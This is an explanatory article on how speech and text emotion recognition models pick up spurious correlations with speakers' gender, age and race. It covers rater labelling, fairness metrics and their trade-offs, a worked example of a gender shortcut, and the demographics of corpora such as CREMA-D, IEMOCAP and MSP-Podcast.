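# Spurious correlations between perceived emotion and age, gender and race in affect models

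## Perceived emotion, training labels and demographic shortcuts

An affect model is a computer program that predicts emotion from speech, text or images. Speech emotion recognition (SER) models take a few seconds of speech and return a word such as "angry" or "happy", or a score for how pleasant the speaker sounds. They are used or wanted for customer service lines, voice assistants and mental health monitoring. Developers collect examples, ask people to label them, and let a learning algorithm find whatever patterns go with the labels, rather than writing the rules themselves.

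Some patterns that affect models can learn from training data concern the speaker and have little to do with the emotion. If women recorded most of the happy clips in a collection, a feminine voice predicts happiness within that collection, and a model can raise its score by using it. Age and race can also serve as cues, as can a name or dialect in written text. It is hard to establish how much affect models depend on such cues, because the training data, the labels and the usual tests all come from the same collections.

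### From recordings to labels

MSP-Podcast is a typical corpus of speech clips, which researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas cut from public podcasts. Version 2.0 holds 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers, according to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026). At least five raters listen to each clip. Each picks one main emotion from a fixed list, may add secondary ones, and scores the clip from 1 to 7 on three scales.

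The fixed list contains emotion categories such as anger, sadness and happiness, but the categories vary considerably between lists. *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models interpret social situations, uses eight, including trust and anticipation, while GoEmotions, a large corpus of Reddit comments, has 27 and a neutral label. The scales measure degrees of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotional expression is), activation or arousal (its energy), and dominance (how much in control the person seems).

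Five raters seldom agree, so developers merge their votes. For the scales, they take the average. For the categories, they usually use majority rule, which accepts an emotion only if more than half the votes name it, or plurality rule, which accepts the emotion with the most votes. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, describes a clip with two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness. Neither rule yields a winner, so the clip is dropped from the corpus. In a version of MSP-Podcast, by Chou's count, majority rule discards 44.81 per cent of the clips and plurality rule 19.85 per cent, so developers train and test models on the clips that listeners found easy to label.

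The alternative is to keep every vote and train on the distribution of votes. The clip above becomes 0.4 frustration, 0.4 anger and 0.2 sadness. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) uses such targets for speech, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) builds them for text by normalising the votes of the three to five people who rated each GoEmotions comment. In Chou's experiments on four English corpora, models trained on all the votes generally did better than those trained on the consensus clips alone.

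For quality control, corpus builders may also exclude raters whose answers consistently differ from everyone else's. This removes careless raters, but an attentive rater who hears emotion differently, perhaps because of where or how they grew up, gets the same low agreement score.

To train the model, developers first turn each recording into numbers, either measurements of the sound spectrum or the output of a speech model such as WavLM, pretrained on large amounts of speech. A classifier converts these numbers into a score for each emotion, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the classifier to bring its scores closer to the raters' labels. These labels are the procedure's only definition of emotion. The developers then test the model on clips they held back, ideally in a speaker-disjoint split, where no speaker appears in both training and test data.

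### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

A passenger whose flight has been cancelled may feel furious, speak politely to the airline, and sound bored to a listener. The fury is the felt emotion, the politeness is the expressed one, and the boredom is the perceived one, which is what raters label. Instructions to raters blur this difference. *CEI* asks them "what emotion does the SPEAKER most likely feel?", but their answer is still an outside observer's inference.

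The best-known criticism of that inference concerns faces. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call it reverse inference, because the observer sees a smile and estimates the probability of happiness given the smile. It is justified only if happy people smile often (reliability), people in other states seldom smile (specificity), both patterns recur across populations and situations (generalizability), and independent evidence shows that the smiling person is happy (validity). Their review found weak reliability, little evidence of specificity in almost any line of research, and hardly any studies that addressed validity. They concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. They also advise replacing the word "accuracy" with "agreement" in such studies. This applies to SER too, where 70 per cent accuracy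 means that a model matched the raters' merged label on 70 per cent of clips.

Later work disputes this in part. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting to emotional material, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression associated with differences in what people reported feeling. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found closely similar meanings across cultures for 21 of 28 dimensions, though this finding concerns perception rather than felt emotion. By contrast, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that, of 13 emotion categories, actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Part of the disagreement is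 statistical. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* reports that Barrett and others suspect the method behind the high counts of distinct emotions favours whatever categories the researchers began with. An average link between facial expression and feeling now looks well supported, but individuals differ so much that it gives little basis for inferring one person's feelings from one clip.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directly compares writers' labels for their own text with other people's labels. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 of their own posts and ticked every emotion each post expressed. Six other people then rated each post. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Raters who shared the writer's age group, gender and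 race came slightly closer to the writer's labels than raters who differed on at least two of the three. Agreement was low partly because the 28 options included similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. The writers labelled what their posts expressed, so the study does not measure what they felt, which nobody else can check.

### Spurious correlation and shortcut

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and chance or some third variable produces the link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because both follow the moon. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. If a classifier has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, it may label a cow on a beach as a camel, and researchers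 say that it learned a spurious correlation between background and animal. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines the term as an association between a class label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this is odd, since the attribute predicts the label very well in the training data. The problem is that the attribute stops predicting the label in other data.

Bell and Wang read 65 papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, would not be used by a human, or did harm. For emotion, these criteria can conflict. A link between feminine voices and happiness is irrelevant to what "happy" means and will fail on a corpus full of cheerful men, but a human might well use it. Raters may hear women as happier than men who speak in the same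 way, in which case the model is imitating people. Here, a spurious correlation therefore means a link between a feature and a label that holds in one dataset, is no part of what the label means, and may vanish or reverse elsewhere.

A demographic shortcut is a model's use of cues to age, gender or race in place of cues to emotion. *CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard case, in which women speak most of the happy utterances. High pitch and a lighter timbre then correlate with the label "happy", and the model learns to rely on them because doing so lowers the training error. As a result, it scores a cheerful man with a deep voice too low for happiness and a woman reading out a train timetable too high. In-domain accuracy (accuracy on test clips from the same corpus) may not suffer, because the test clips usually have the same imbalance.

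A model does not necessarily use every cue it encodes. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained models to find disease in chest X-rays and measured how accurately the patient's age could be predicted from each model's internal representations. Among models that encoded age about equally well, those trained on balanced data had a performance gap of 1.6 per cent per decade of age, compared with 47 per cent for those trained on data with an artificial link between age and disease. Being able to recover a speaker's gender from an affect model is therefore weak evidence that its predictions depend on gender. Testing for that dependence requires an intervention to see whether the predictions change.

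### Three routes from group to label

Uneven sampling of speakers is the most familiar way for a group and a label to become linked. The link arises when the mix of emotions differs between groups, for instance if the women in a podcast corpus mostly host comedy shows and the men mostly argue about politics. Collecting recordings of angry women and amused men would break it. A corpus that contains few women can leave a model poorly fitted to women's voices, but that shortage alone doesn't link any emotion to them. *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*, by Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues, used a corpus with this shortage, an early version of MSP-Podcast in which 18 per cent of the training samples were female.

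Raters' stereotypes enter the data later, at the labelling stage. If listeners call a firm tone "angry" in one group and "neutral" in another, the label depends on the speaker's group, and recruiting a balanced set of speakers does not fix this. Gorrostieta and colleagues point out that models estimate people's impressions and so pick up their biases, but they did not test the raters in their own data. Majority voting helps only against idiosyncratic raters. When most of the five raters share a stereotype, the majority label reflects it and any dissenting rating is discarded. The raters' labels also serve as the correct answers in testing, so a model that learns the stereotype is scored as correct for reproducing it.

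Groups may express the same feeling in different ways or to different degrees, and information about the group could then help a model interpret an expression correctly. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found that many facial movements accompanied similar experiences in Japan and the Western samples but differed in intensity. Similarly, breast cancer is more common in women, so a diagnostic model that ignored sex might perform worse. Brown and colleagues therefore count the influence of age or sex as a shortcut only where it worsens fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what "considerably" means. That rule is harder to apply to perceived emotion, which has no equivalent of a biopsy and can only be checked by asking more raters.

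Researchers cannot distinguish these routes from corpus counts alone. If raters called 30 per cent of women's clips happy and 20 per cent of men's, the women's clips may have come from more cheerful programmes, the raters may have expected women to be cheerful, or the women may have expressed happiness more openly in their voices. Any mixture of the three could produce the same numbers. To separate them, researchers have to hold something fixed, such as the delivery while varying the voice, or the situation in which everyone speaks.

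### Measuring the gap

Imagine a test set with 100 clips from women and 100 from men, in which raters labelled 40 clips in each group as happy. A model produces these results:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips that raters labelled happy | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Clips that the model called happy | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Clips on which both agree on happy | 36 | 20 | 56 |

Precision is the share of clips the model labeled "happy" that the raters also labeled happy, 56 of 72, or 0.78. Recall is the share of the raters' happy clips that the model identified, 56 of 80, or 0.70. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.78 × 0.70 / (0.78 + 0.70), or 0.74. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a model cannot get a high F1 by labeling everything happy. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. The F1 for clips that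 are not happy is 0.84, and the macro-F1 is 0.79. These figures do not show whether the model treats women and men differently.

The true positive rate is recall within one group. The model labelled 36 of the women's 40 happy clips as happy (0.90) and 20 of the men's 40 (0.50), a true positive rate gap of 0.40. The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often the model predicts "happy" for each group, regardless of the raters' labels. The model predicted "happy" for 48 per cent of the women's clips and 24 per cent of the men's, a gap of 0.24.

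With several emotions, researchers must combine the gaps into one number. Tsai and colleagues square the true positive rate differences for every emotion and pair of groups, average the squares and take the square root. With "happy" and "not happy" as the classes, this gives 0.30 instead of 0.40 in the example. For demographic parity, they measure how far a group's rate is from the overall rate, here 36 per cent, so the gap of 0.24 becomes 0.12. Gaps from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

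If the women in a test set really do sound happy more often than the men, a model that agrees with the raters on every clip has a demographic parity gap but no true positive rate gap. Gorrostieta and colleagues preferred a criterion based on true positive rates because forcing parity can push a model into wrong decisions. But that criterion assumes the labels are correct. If the raters' stereotypes produced the difference, a model that agrees with them on every clip still has no true positive rate gap, and the measure misses the bias.

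### The groups that studies record

Every such gap depends on how the study defines its groups. Most studies record gender as two categories and race, if at all, in the broad terms of the US census. Gorrostieta and colleagues treat gender as binary and concede that this is not entirely valid. The corpus builders had identified the speakers and their gender from names mentioned in the podcast or its description. Tsai and colleagues could test fairness by race and age only on CREMA-D, because their other two corpora record gender alone. Li and colleagues tried to recruit non-binary and Hispanic participants but found too few on their platform, so they compared only women and men who are Black, White or Asian. They also had too few people in each combination of age, gender and race to say which trait mattered.

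Measured gaps between demographic groups rarely include non-binary speakers, and a category such as "Asian" averages people with very different first languages and accents. The categories also differ from the cues a shortcut uses. A model responds to pitch, timbre, accent and choice of words, without access to the category a speaker entered on a form. It may treat a man with a high voice as it treats women, while the study counts him among the men. When this happens often, the measured gap between women and men is smaller than the effect of the voice itself.

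## Why using a speaker's group can raise test accuracy

An invented corpus simple enough to calculate by hand shows most clearly how much a model gains from using gender as a cue, and who is worse off as a result.

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of happy and angry clips. Women speak half of the clips and men the other half, but 80 per cent of the women's clips are happy, compared with 20 per cent of the men's. Each clip has one expressive cue, s, a number that sums up how cheerful the delivery is. Within each emotion, s is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +1 for happy clips and −1 for angry clips. These distributions are the same for women and men.

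A model that ignores gender is most accurate when it labels a clip happy if s is above 0, the midpoint between the two curves. It misses a happy clip when s falls more than one standard deviation below the happy average, which is the case for 15.9 per cent of happy clips. It mislabels angry clips equally often, so it is right on 84.1 per cent of clips for both women and men.

A model that is also given the speaker's gender can apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of happiness before measuring the clip by the strength of the evidence in it. This strength is the ratio of the two curves' heights at s, e^(−(s−1)²/2) divided by e^(−(s+1)²/2), which simplifies to e^(2s). The odds that a woman's clip is happy start at 80 to 20, or 4, and become 4 × e^(2s). They favour happiness when s is above −ln(4)/2, or −0.693. A man's odds start at 1/4, so his threshold is +0.693. About a third of all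 clips fall between the two thresholds, and the model classifies these as happy if the speaker is a woman and angry if the speaker is a man.

The women's threshold lies 1.693 standard deviations below the average happy clip and 0.307 above the average angry clip, so the model recognises 95.48 per cent of women's happy clips and 62.05 per cent of their angry ones. For men, it recognises 62.05 per cent of happy clips and 95.48 per cent of angry ones. In-domain accuracy is 0.8 × 95.48 + 0.2 × 62.05, or 88.8 per cent. On a corpus where half of each gender's clips are happy, both weights become 0.5 and accuracy drops to 78.8 per cent. If the skew reverses, so that 80 per cent of the men's clips and 20 per cent of the women's are happy, accuracy drops to 68.7 per cent.

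| Accuracy (per cent) | Same skew as in training | Balanced within each gender | Skew reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Cue and gender | 88.8 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| Gender only | 80.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |

With these fixed thresholds, using gender raises test accuracy only when at least 66 per cent of the women's clips are happy and the same share of the men's are angry.

Even in-domain, the higher average accuracy hides more errors on happy men and angry women. The model that uses gender calls 37.9 per cent of happy men angry but only 4.5 per cent of happy women, while the model without gender gets 15.9 per cent of both groups wrong. Using gender also makes the model misclassify angry women as often as happy men. In 1,000 women's clips with the training skew, it produces 91 fewer errors on happy clips and 44 more on angry ones. The model also exaggerates the skew, calling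 84 per cent of the women's clips happy when 80 per cent are.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label beyond the core feature in training but not in deployment. Gender fits this definition when a model moves from the skewed corpus to the balanced one. In the reversed corpus, gender is still informative, but its correlation with emotion is the opposite of the one in training, which hurts the model more than no correlation would.

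*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical case with the same structure. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In the worked example, gender corresponds to the token and the 80 per cent to the pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues point out that tests on data from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish such a rule from the intended solution.

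### Is gender legitimate evidence?

Speech researchers have often held that emotion recognisers should use the speaker's gender. *Gender Identification in a Two-Level Hierarchical Speech Emotion Recognition System* describes a common design in which one classifier identifies the speaker's gender and passes the clip to an emotion model built for that gender. Earlier studies reported that this design raised accuracy by about 5 per cent on average and by up to 10.36 per cent.

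Gains from newer systems are smaller and less consistent. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on MSP-Podcast to predict gender alongside arousal, valence and dominance. The model's average agreement with the raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.6588 to 0.6605, but its agreement on arousal fell slightly. *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Multi-Task Learning and Dynamic Feature Fusion* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained on the same corpus but tested on two others. Adding gender prediction as the only extra task lowered emotion accuracy from 38.75 to 36.42 per cent on one and from 23.60 to 23.38 per cent on the other. The paper's best model combined gender prediction with speaker and speech recognition, so these results don't prove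 that gender information hurts accuracy.

Accuracy figures like these combine two ways that gender can help a model. First, it can help the model interpret the sound itself. A pitch of 200 Hz is ordinary for a woman, whose neutral speech typically lies between 165 and 255 Hz, but high for a man, whose neutral speech typically stays below about 180 Hz. A model that knows the speaker's gender can tell a raised voice from a naturally high one, and that knowledge should carry over to other corpora. Second, gender can help through the base rates, meaning the proportion of happy clips in each group, which are specific to the corpus. The worked example is designed so that gender helps only in this second way.

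The argument for using base rates is that they are true of the population in question. In the example, ignoring them adds 47 errors per 1,000 clips and makes the model's probabilities wrong. For a clip with s = 0.5, the model without gender gives a 73 per cent chance of happiness, but 92 per cent of women's clips with that value are happy, compared with 40 per cent of men's.

Women and men do differ in facial expression, but the differences are modest. *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* found that women smiled in 8.76 percentage points more videos than men in the United States, 6.06 more in Germany and 5.65 more in the United Kingdom, with no significant difference in the study's other two countries. Differences of that size would barely help a classifier. If 54 per cent of women's clips and 46 per cent of men's were happy in the worked example, using gender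 would raise accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Smiling in videos is different from sounding happy in podcasts, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but it suggests that gender helps a model mainly when a corpus is far more skewed than ordinary life.

The base rate also depends on whether the model is meant to predict felt, expressed or perceived emotion. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, women who watched joyful videos showed significantly more positive facial expressions than men but did not report significantly different levels of joy. A prior learned from expressions would therefore overstate the difference in feeling. If the labels record perceived emotion, a gap caused by raters' stereotypes will reappear in every corpus that similar raters label, and will look like a stable fact about women.

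Base rates also change between settings. Lertpetchpun and colleagues had 29,243 neutral clips and 1,120 fearful ones for training, but the organisers of their challenge built a test set with 400 clips of each of eight emotions. When the team trained on equal numbers of each emotion, agreement on valence rose from 0.5574 to 0.7334 on their validation data. The proportions of emotions shifted because the organisers chose new ones, without reference to gender. *Advanced differential evolution for gender-aware English speech emotion recognition* reports that the emotions showing gender differences also varied with the dataset, and names this as an obstacle to real use.

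The philosophical paper *Beyond accuracy* distinguishes the accuracy of a statistic from its projectability, which is whether anyone may legitimately extend it to cases they have not observed. In the example, "80 per cent of the women's clips are happy" is accurate, but it only describes the clips somebody collected, so it doesn't justify expecting the next woman who phones a call centre to be happy.

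Developers could measure the proportions afresh in each setting, which would answer the objection that proportions from one corpus may not hold elsewhere. With new thresholds, the model that uses gender would get back to 88.8 per cent even on the reversed corpus. But developers would need emotion labels and gender records from every place of use, and the errors would still fall on people who are atypical of their group, which in the reversed corpus means happy women and angry men. An angry caller who needs a supervisor, for example, can be misclassified because most of their group is happy. Whether a few points of average accuracy justify such errors is a moral question that better data cannot settle.

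### Equal predictions or equal errors

Fairness measures cannot settle the matter, because they conflict with one another whenever base rates differ between groups. For example, demographic parity (a parity gap of 0) conflicts with equal error rates (also called equalised odds or separation). Equal error rates require a model to recognise the same share of happy clips in both groups and to mistake the same share of angry clips for happy.

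Let t be the share of happy clips that the model calls happy and f the share of angry clips that it calls happy, and suppose both are the same for every group. If a group's base rate of happy clips is p, the model calls p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (t − f) of its clips happy. The women's figure minus the men's is therefore the difference in their base rates times (t − f). Demographic parity requires this product to be 0, so either the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, the model calls happy and angry clips happy equally often, and its output carries no information about emotion.

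In the worked example, the model that ignores gender has t = 0.841 and f = 0.159. Its error rates are equal across genders, but its parity gap is 0.6 × 0.682, or 0.41. A perfect model has a gap of 0.6. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) reports this as a standard complaint against demographic parity, along with the objection that a model can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) gives the proof for yes-or-no labels, and Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend it to scores.

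In the example, the most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity by labelling half of each group's clips happy needs a threshold of +0.71 for women and −0.71 for men. It is right on 68.3 per cent of clips and labels 38.6 per cent of happy women angry. Demographic parity therefore makes the model use gender in the opposite direction instead of removing it from the decision. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes more generally that the best decision rule under parity usually relies on the sensitive attribute.

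*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that a model can match error rates across groups and still reach demographic parity if only one error rate has to match. For example, a model could recognise 84.1 per cent of happy clips in both groups and reach demographic parity by calling 67 per cent of angry men happy. A true positive rate gap that covers both "happy" and "angry" would reveal this, because the rate for angry clips captures the other error rate.

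The case for using base rates rests on calibration. A score is calibrated if, among the clips that a model rates 80 per cent likely to be happy, 80 per cent are happy in each group. The model that uses gender is calibrated in-domain but has very unequal errors, while the model that ignores gender has equal errors but is not calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that, unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, no score can be calibrated within groups and also have the same average for each group's happy clips and for each group's angry clips. The theorem came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Critics pointed to its unequal errors between Black and white defendants, defenders pointed to its calibration, and both descriptions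 were correct.

Weakening calibration does not remove its conflict with equalised odds. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) replaced calibration with the looser condition that the gap between the groups' average scores should match the gap between their base rates, and still found a conflict outside trivial cases. A longer list of criteria does not help either. Smola and Smola prove that a model can pass any finite checklist while the groups still differ on some criterion not on the list.

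### Changing the speaker and nothing else

An alternative to comparing group rates is to ask whether the output for a single clip would change if only the speaker's gender changed. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing only that attribute would never change its output. In the worked example, the threshold at 0 is counterfactually invariant to gender, but the gender thresholds are not, because changing the speaker's gender would flip the output for every clip between −0.693 and +0.693.

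Veitch and colleagues show that the consequences of invariance depend on the causal structure. When the label causes the features, as a reviewer's opinion of a film causes the words of the review, every invariant predictor has equal error rates across groups but need not satisfy demographic parity. They also prove that the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best invariant predictor on new data, provided the causal structure and the overall mix of labels stay the same. The first row of the table illustrates this. Half of the clips are happy in all three corpora, so the threshold at 0 is 84.1 per cent accurate in each. If 90 per cent of the new clips were angry, that threshold would no longer be the best, even if the label had no link to gender.

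For perceived emotion, the direction of cause is debatable. If the label stands for the emotion the speaker expressed, then the emotion shaped the sound, as in the worked example. But raters label a recording after hearing it, much as readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, and Veitch and colleagues use such votes as their example of features that cause the label. In that structure, an invariant model must satisfy demographic parity if a hidden common cause produced the link between group and label. If the link is purely spurious and arose only from which examples entered the dataset, the model must instead have equal error rates across groups. Corpus builders do choose their clips, which favors requiring equal error rates, but label counts alone cannot show that selection was the only source of the link. Meeting the right group criterion also doesn't prove that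 a model would treat each clip the same way whatever the speaker's group. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether a link is spurious.

### Why training finds such cues early

The worked example assumes a model that weighs evidence perfectly. Real networks learn in many small steps, and several recent results explain why they tend to learn easy cues first and then rely on them too much.

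*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, by splitting their output into separate patterns. In the standard approximation it builds on, the error on each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the step size and λ measures how strongly the pattern is present in the training data. A pattern with four times the λ reaches the same accuracy in a quarter of the time. The paper shows that the patterns for the largest clusters of examples have the largest λ. In the worked corpus those clusters would be happy women and angry men, each 40 per cent of the clips. Because examples within a cluster vary, these patterns also have more influence on the trained network's output, so longer training does not remove them.

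How easily a model can extract a cue matters, as well as how often the cue occurs. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built artificial datasets with a core feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a less reliable shortcut, then varied how strongly each appeared in the input. Because the two features were correlated, some reliance on the shortcut was statistically optimal, so they counted only the reliance beyond that. Linear models showed little excess reliance, but networks with a single nonlinear layer did, and the excess grew with depth. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, networks relied on it more than on the core feature. An image network likewise relied more on a large circle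 than on a smaller square that predicted the label better.

Gender seems to be easy for models to detect in speech. On corpora they had not trained on, Wang and colleagues' models identified the speaker's gender with 90 to 99 per cent accuracy and emotion with 23 to 41 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models chose between two genders and up to eight emotions, but chance levels alone cannot explain such a large difference. A network trained on a skewed corpus may therefore rely on gender more than the thresholds of ±0.693 would justify, and its losses on a balanced corpus could exceed those in the table.

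LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied how the two kinds of feature compete throughout training. In their task, the label depends on whether two bits of the input differ, so neither bit alone predicts it, while a third bit agrees with the label most of the time. They proved that a small nonlinear network learns the third bit first, at an exponential rate, and that its growth holds back learning of the real rule. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the third bit agrees with the label and 0 on the rest. This happens even when there is roughly enough data to learn the real rule if the third bit were absent.

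That final result requires an almost perfect correlation, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the input grows. For a fixed share of exceptions, like the 20 per cent in the worked example, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence. It suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but keeps the shortcut, and that separate parts of the network compute the two. Their analysis of the early phase also holds for weaker correlations.

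Tsai and colleagues based their method for reducing bias in SER on this early preference. They stop training a first model partway through and treat the clips it classifies most confidently as likely to contain spurious patterns. They test the method on corpora where they introduced a gender skew of about 20 to 1, compared with the 4 to 1 used here. With happiness odds of 20 to 1 for women and 1 to 20 for men, the best in-domain rule for the worked example would label 69 per cent of happy men angry. The method needs no gender labels, but the early-stopped model also confidently classifies clips whose emotion is obvious, and confidence alone does not distinguish these from clips it classified correctly using the speaker's gender.

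## Who speaks and who labels in the emotion corpora

The 80-to-20 skew in the worked example is fictional. To measure the skew in a real corpus, researchers need the emotion that raters heard in each clip and the speaker's demographic group. Corpus builders publish the emotion labels, but most noted nothing about the speakers except gender.

### Actors

CREMA-D is the main exception. *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, by Cao, Cooper and colleagues, describes 7,442 clips from 91 actors, 48 men and 43 women, aged 20 to 74. The actors spoke 12 fixed sentences while expressing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state.

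Later papers disagree about the number of women. *CopyPaste* (2020) repeats the total of 91 but splits it into 48 men and 48 women, which makes 96. Chou and *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) both give 48 men and 43 women, and the clip counts support this split. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (Lin, Chou and Lee, 2025) lists the make-up of five test sets that together hold all but four of the 7,442 clips. Men spoke 3,928 of these and women 3,510, which at about 82 clips per actor gives 48 men and 43 women.

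The same test sets show who is scarce. Caucasian actors spoke 67 per cent of the clips, African American actors 25 per cent and Asian actors 8 per cent. The Asian share comes to 568 clips, the work of about seven people, and one of the five test sets has none of them. Any gap that a study finds for Asian speakers on CREMA-D therefore depends heavily on how seven people act. Age is somewhat better spread, with 56 per cent of the clips from actors aged 20 to 35 and 20 per cent from actors of 50 or over. (The paper's training sets are no guide to the corpus, because Lin, Chou and Lee skewed them on purpose.)

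CREMA-D's 2,443 raters were 18 to 89 years old, according to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*. They judged the clips from the voice alone, from the face alone, and from both together. Chou notes that many SER studies trained on labels from people who had also seen the face, or did not say which labels they used. The choice of labels matters because raters who only heard the voice picked the actor's intended emotion just 40.9 per cent of the time. A voice model trained on CREMA-D therefore learns mostly how listeners perceived a performance, which often differs from the emotion the actor was asked to convey.

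IEMOCAP has far fewer speakers. Each of its five sessions pairs one man with one woman, and the corpus contains 151 scripted and improvised conversations in all. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) holds out the fifth session for testing. A gender gap measured on that session compares one man with one woman, so it can't be distinguished from an ordinary difference between two people. *CopyPaste* instead tests on each session in turn, which raises the number of test speakers to ten.

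Only six people labelled IEMOCAP, according to *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), and each clip has at least three ratings. One rater with a firm idea of how women sound when angry can therefore influence a large share of the labels. The same paper reports 1,496 raters for MSP-IMPROV, another corpus of acted dialogue between two speakers, and 12,913 for the training portion of one MSP-Podcast release.

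### Podcasts, television and Reddit

MSP-Podcast uses spontaneous speech instead of actors. Its make-up changes with every release, so any count needs a version number. The early version that Gorrostieta and colleagues used underrepresented women, whereas *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) drew 49,018 clips from version 1.10, 24,466 from men and 24,552 from women. The researchers selected that subset, so its balance doesn't show that the whole corpus is balanced.

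BIIC-Podcast is the Taiwanese Mandarin counterpart. A different team built it, but its raters followed the same protocol, according to *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026), so the pair is useful for comparing languages. *Is It Still Fair?* uses 18,706 clips from it, although the paper's counts for men (9,654) and women (9,326) add up to 18,980. Neither corpus records the speakers' age or race, because the podcast hosts did not report them to the corpus builders.

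MELD is made from the American sitcom *Friends* and, according to *MetaEmo*, contains 1,433 dialogues. The show's six main characters are three women and three men, all white and young. Besides linking emotion to gender, a model trained on MELD can learn that a particular character is usually sarcastic, which is useless outside the show.

Text corpora tend to record even less. The Reddit users who wrote the GoEmotions comments go by pseudonyms. *SHALA-LLM* notes that when no two raters agreed on any emotion for a comment, the builders brought in two more, and that raters could leave comments unlabelled if they found them too hard. Without a record of who wrote the comments, nobody can count how emotions are distributed between women and men or across dialects. Li and colleagues did record age, gender and race for both writers and raters, but their collection of posts is small.

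| Corpus | Who speaks or writes | Origin of the emotion | Recorded about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 48 men, 43 women | Acted, fixed sentences | Gender, age, race, ethnicity |
| IEMOCAP | 5 men, 5 women | Acted dialogue | Gender |
| MSP-IMPROV | Pairs of actors | Acted dialogue | Gender |
| MSP-Podcast | 3,641 podcast speakers (version 2.0) | Spontaneous speech | Gender |
| BIIC-Podcast | Podcast speakers in Taiwan | Spontaneous speech | Gender |
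| MELD | Cast of *Friends* | Scripted television | Character's name |
| GoEmotions | Reddit users | Written comments | Nothing |

### Too few people, or too few of their emotions

*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) distinguishes representational bias from stereotypical bias. Representational bias means that some groups supply far fewer examples than others, whatever the labels, as when a corpus has too few Asian actors. Stereotypical bias means that a group supplies more or less than its share of a particular emotion, as when women supply too many of the happy examples. The invented corpus in the worked example has as many women as men, so it has no representational bias on gender, but its stereotypical bias is severe.

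"Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias: A Case Study on Facial Expression Recognition" collects 17 measures of demographic bias. Several come from ecology, where researchers have long studied how evenly species share a habitat. When applied to 20 datasets of facial expressions, many of the measures ranked the datasets in nearly the same order, and the paper recommends a handful of them.

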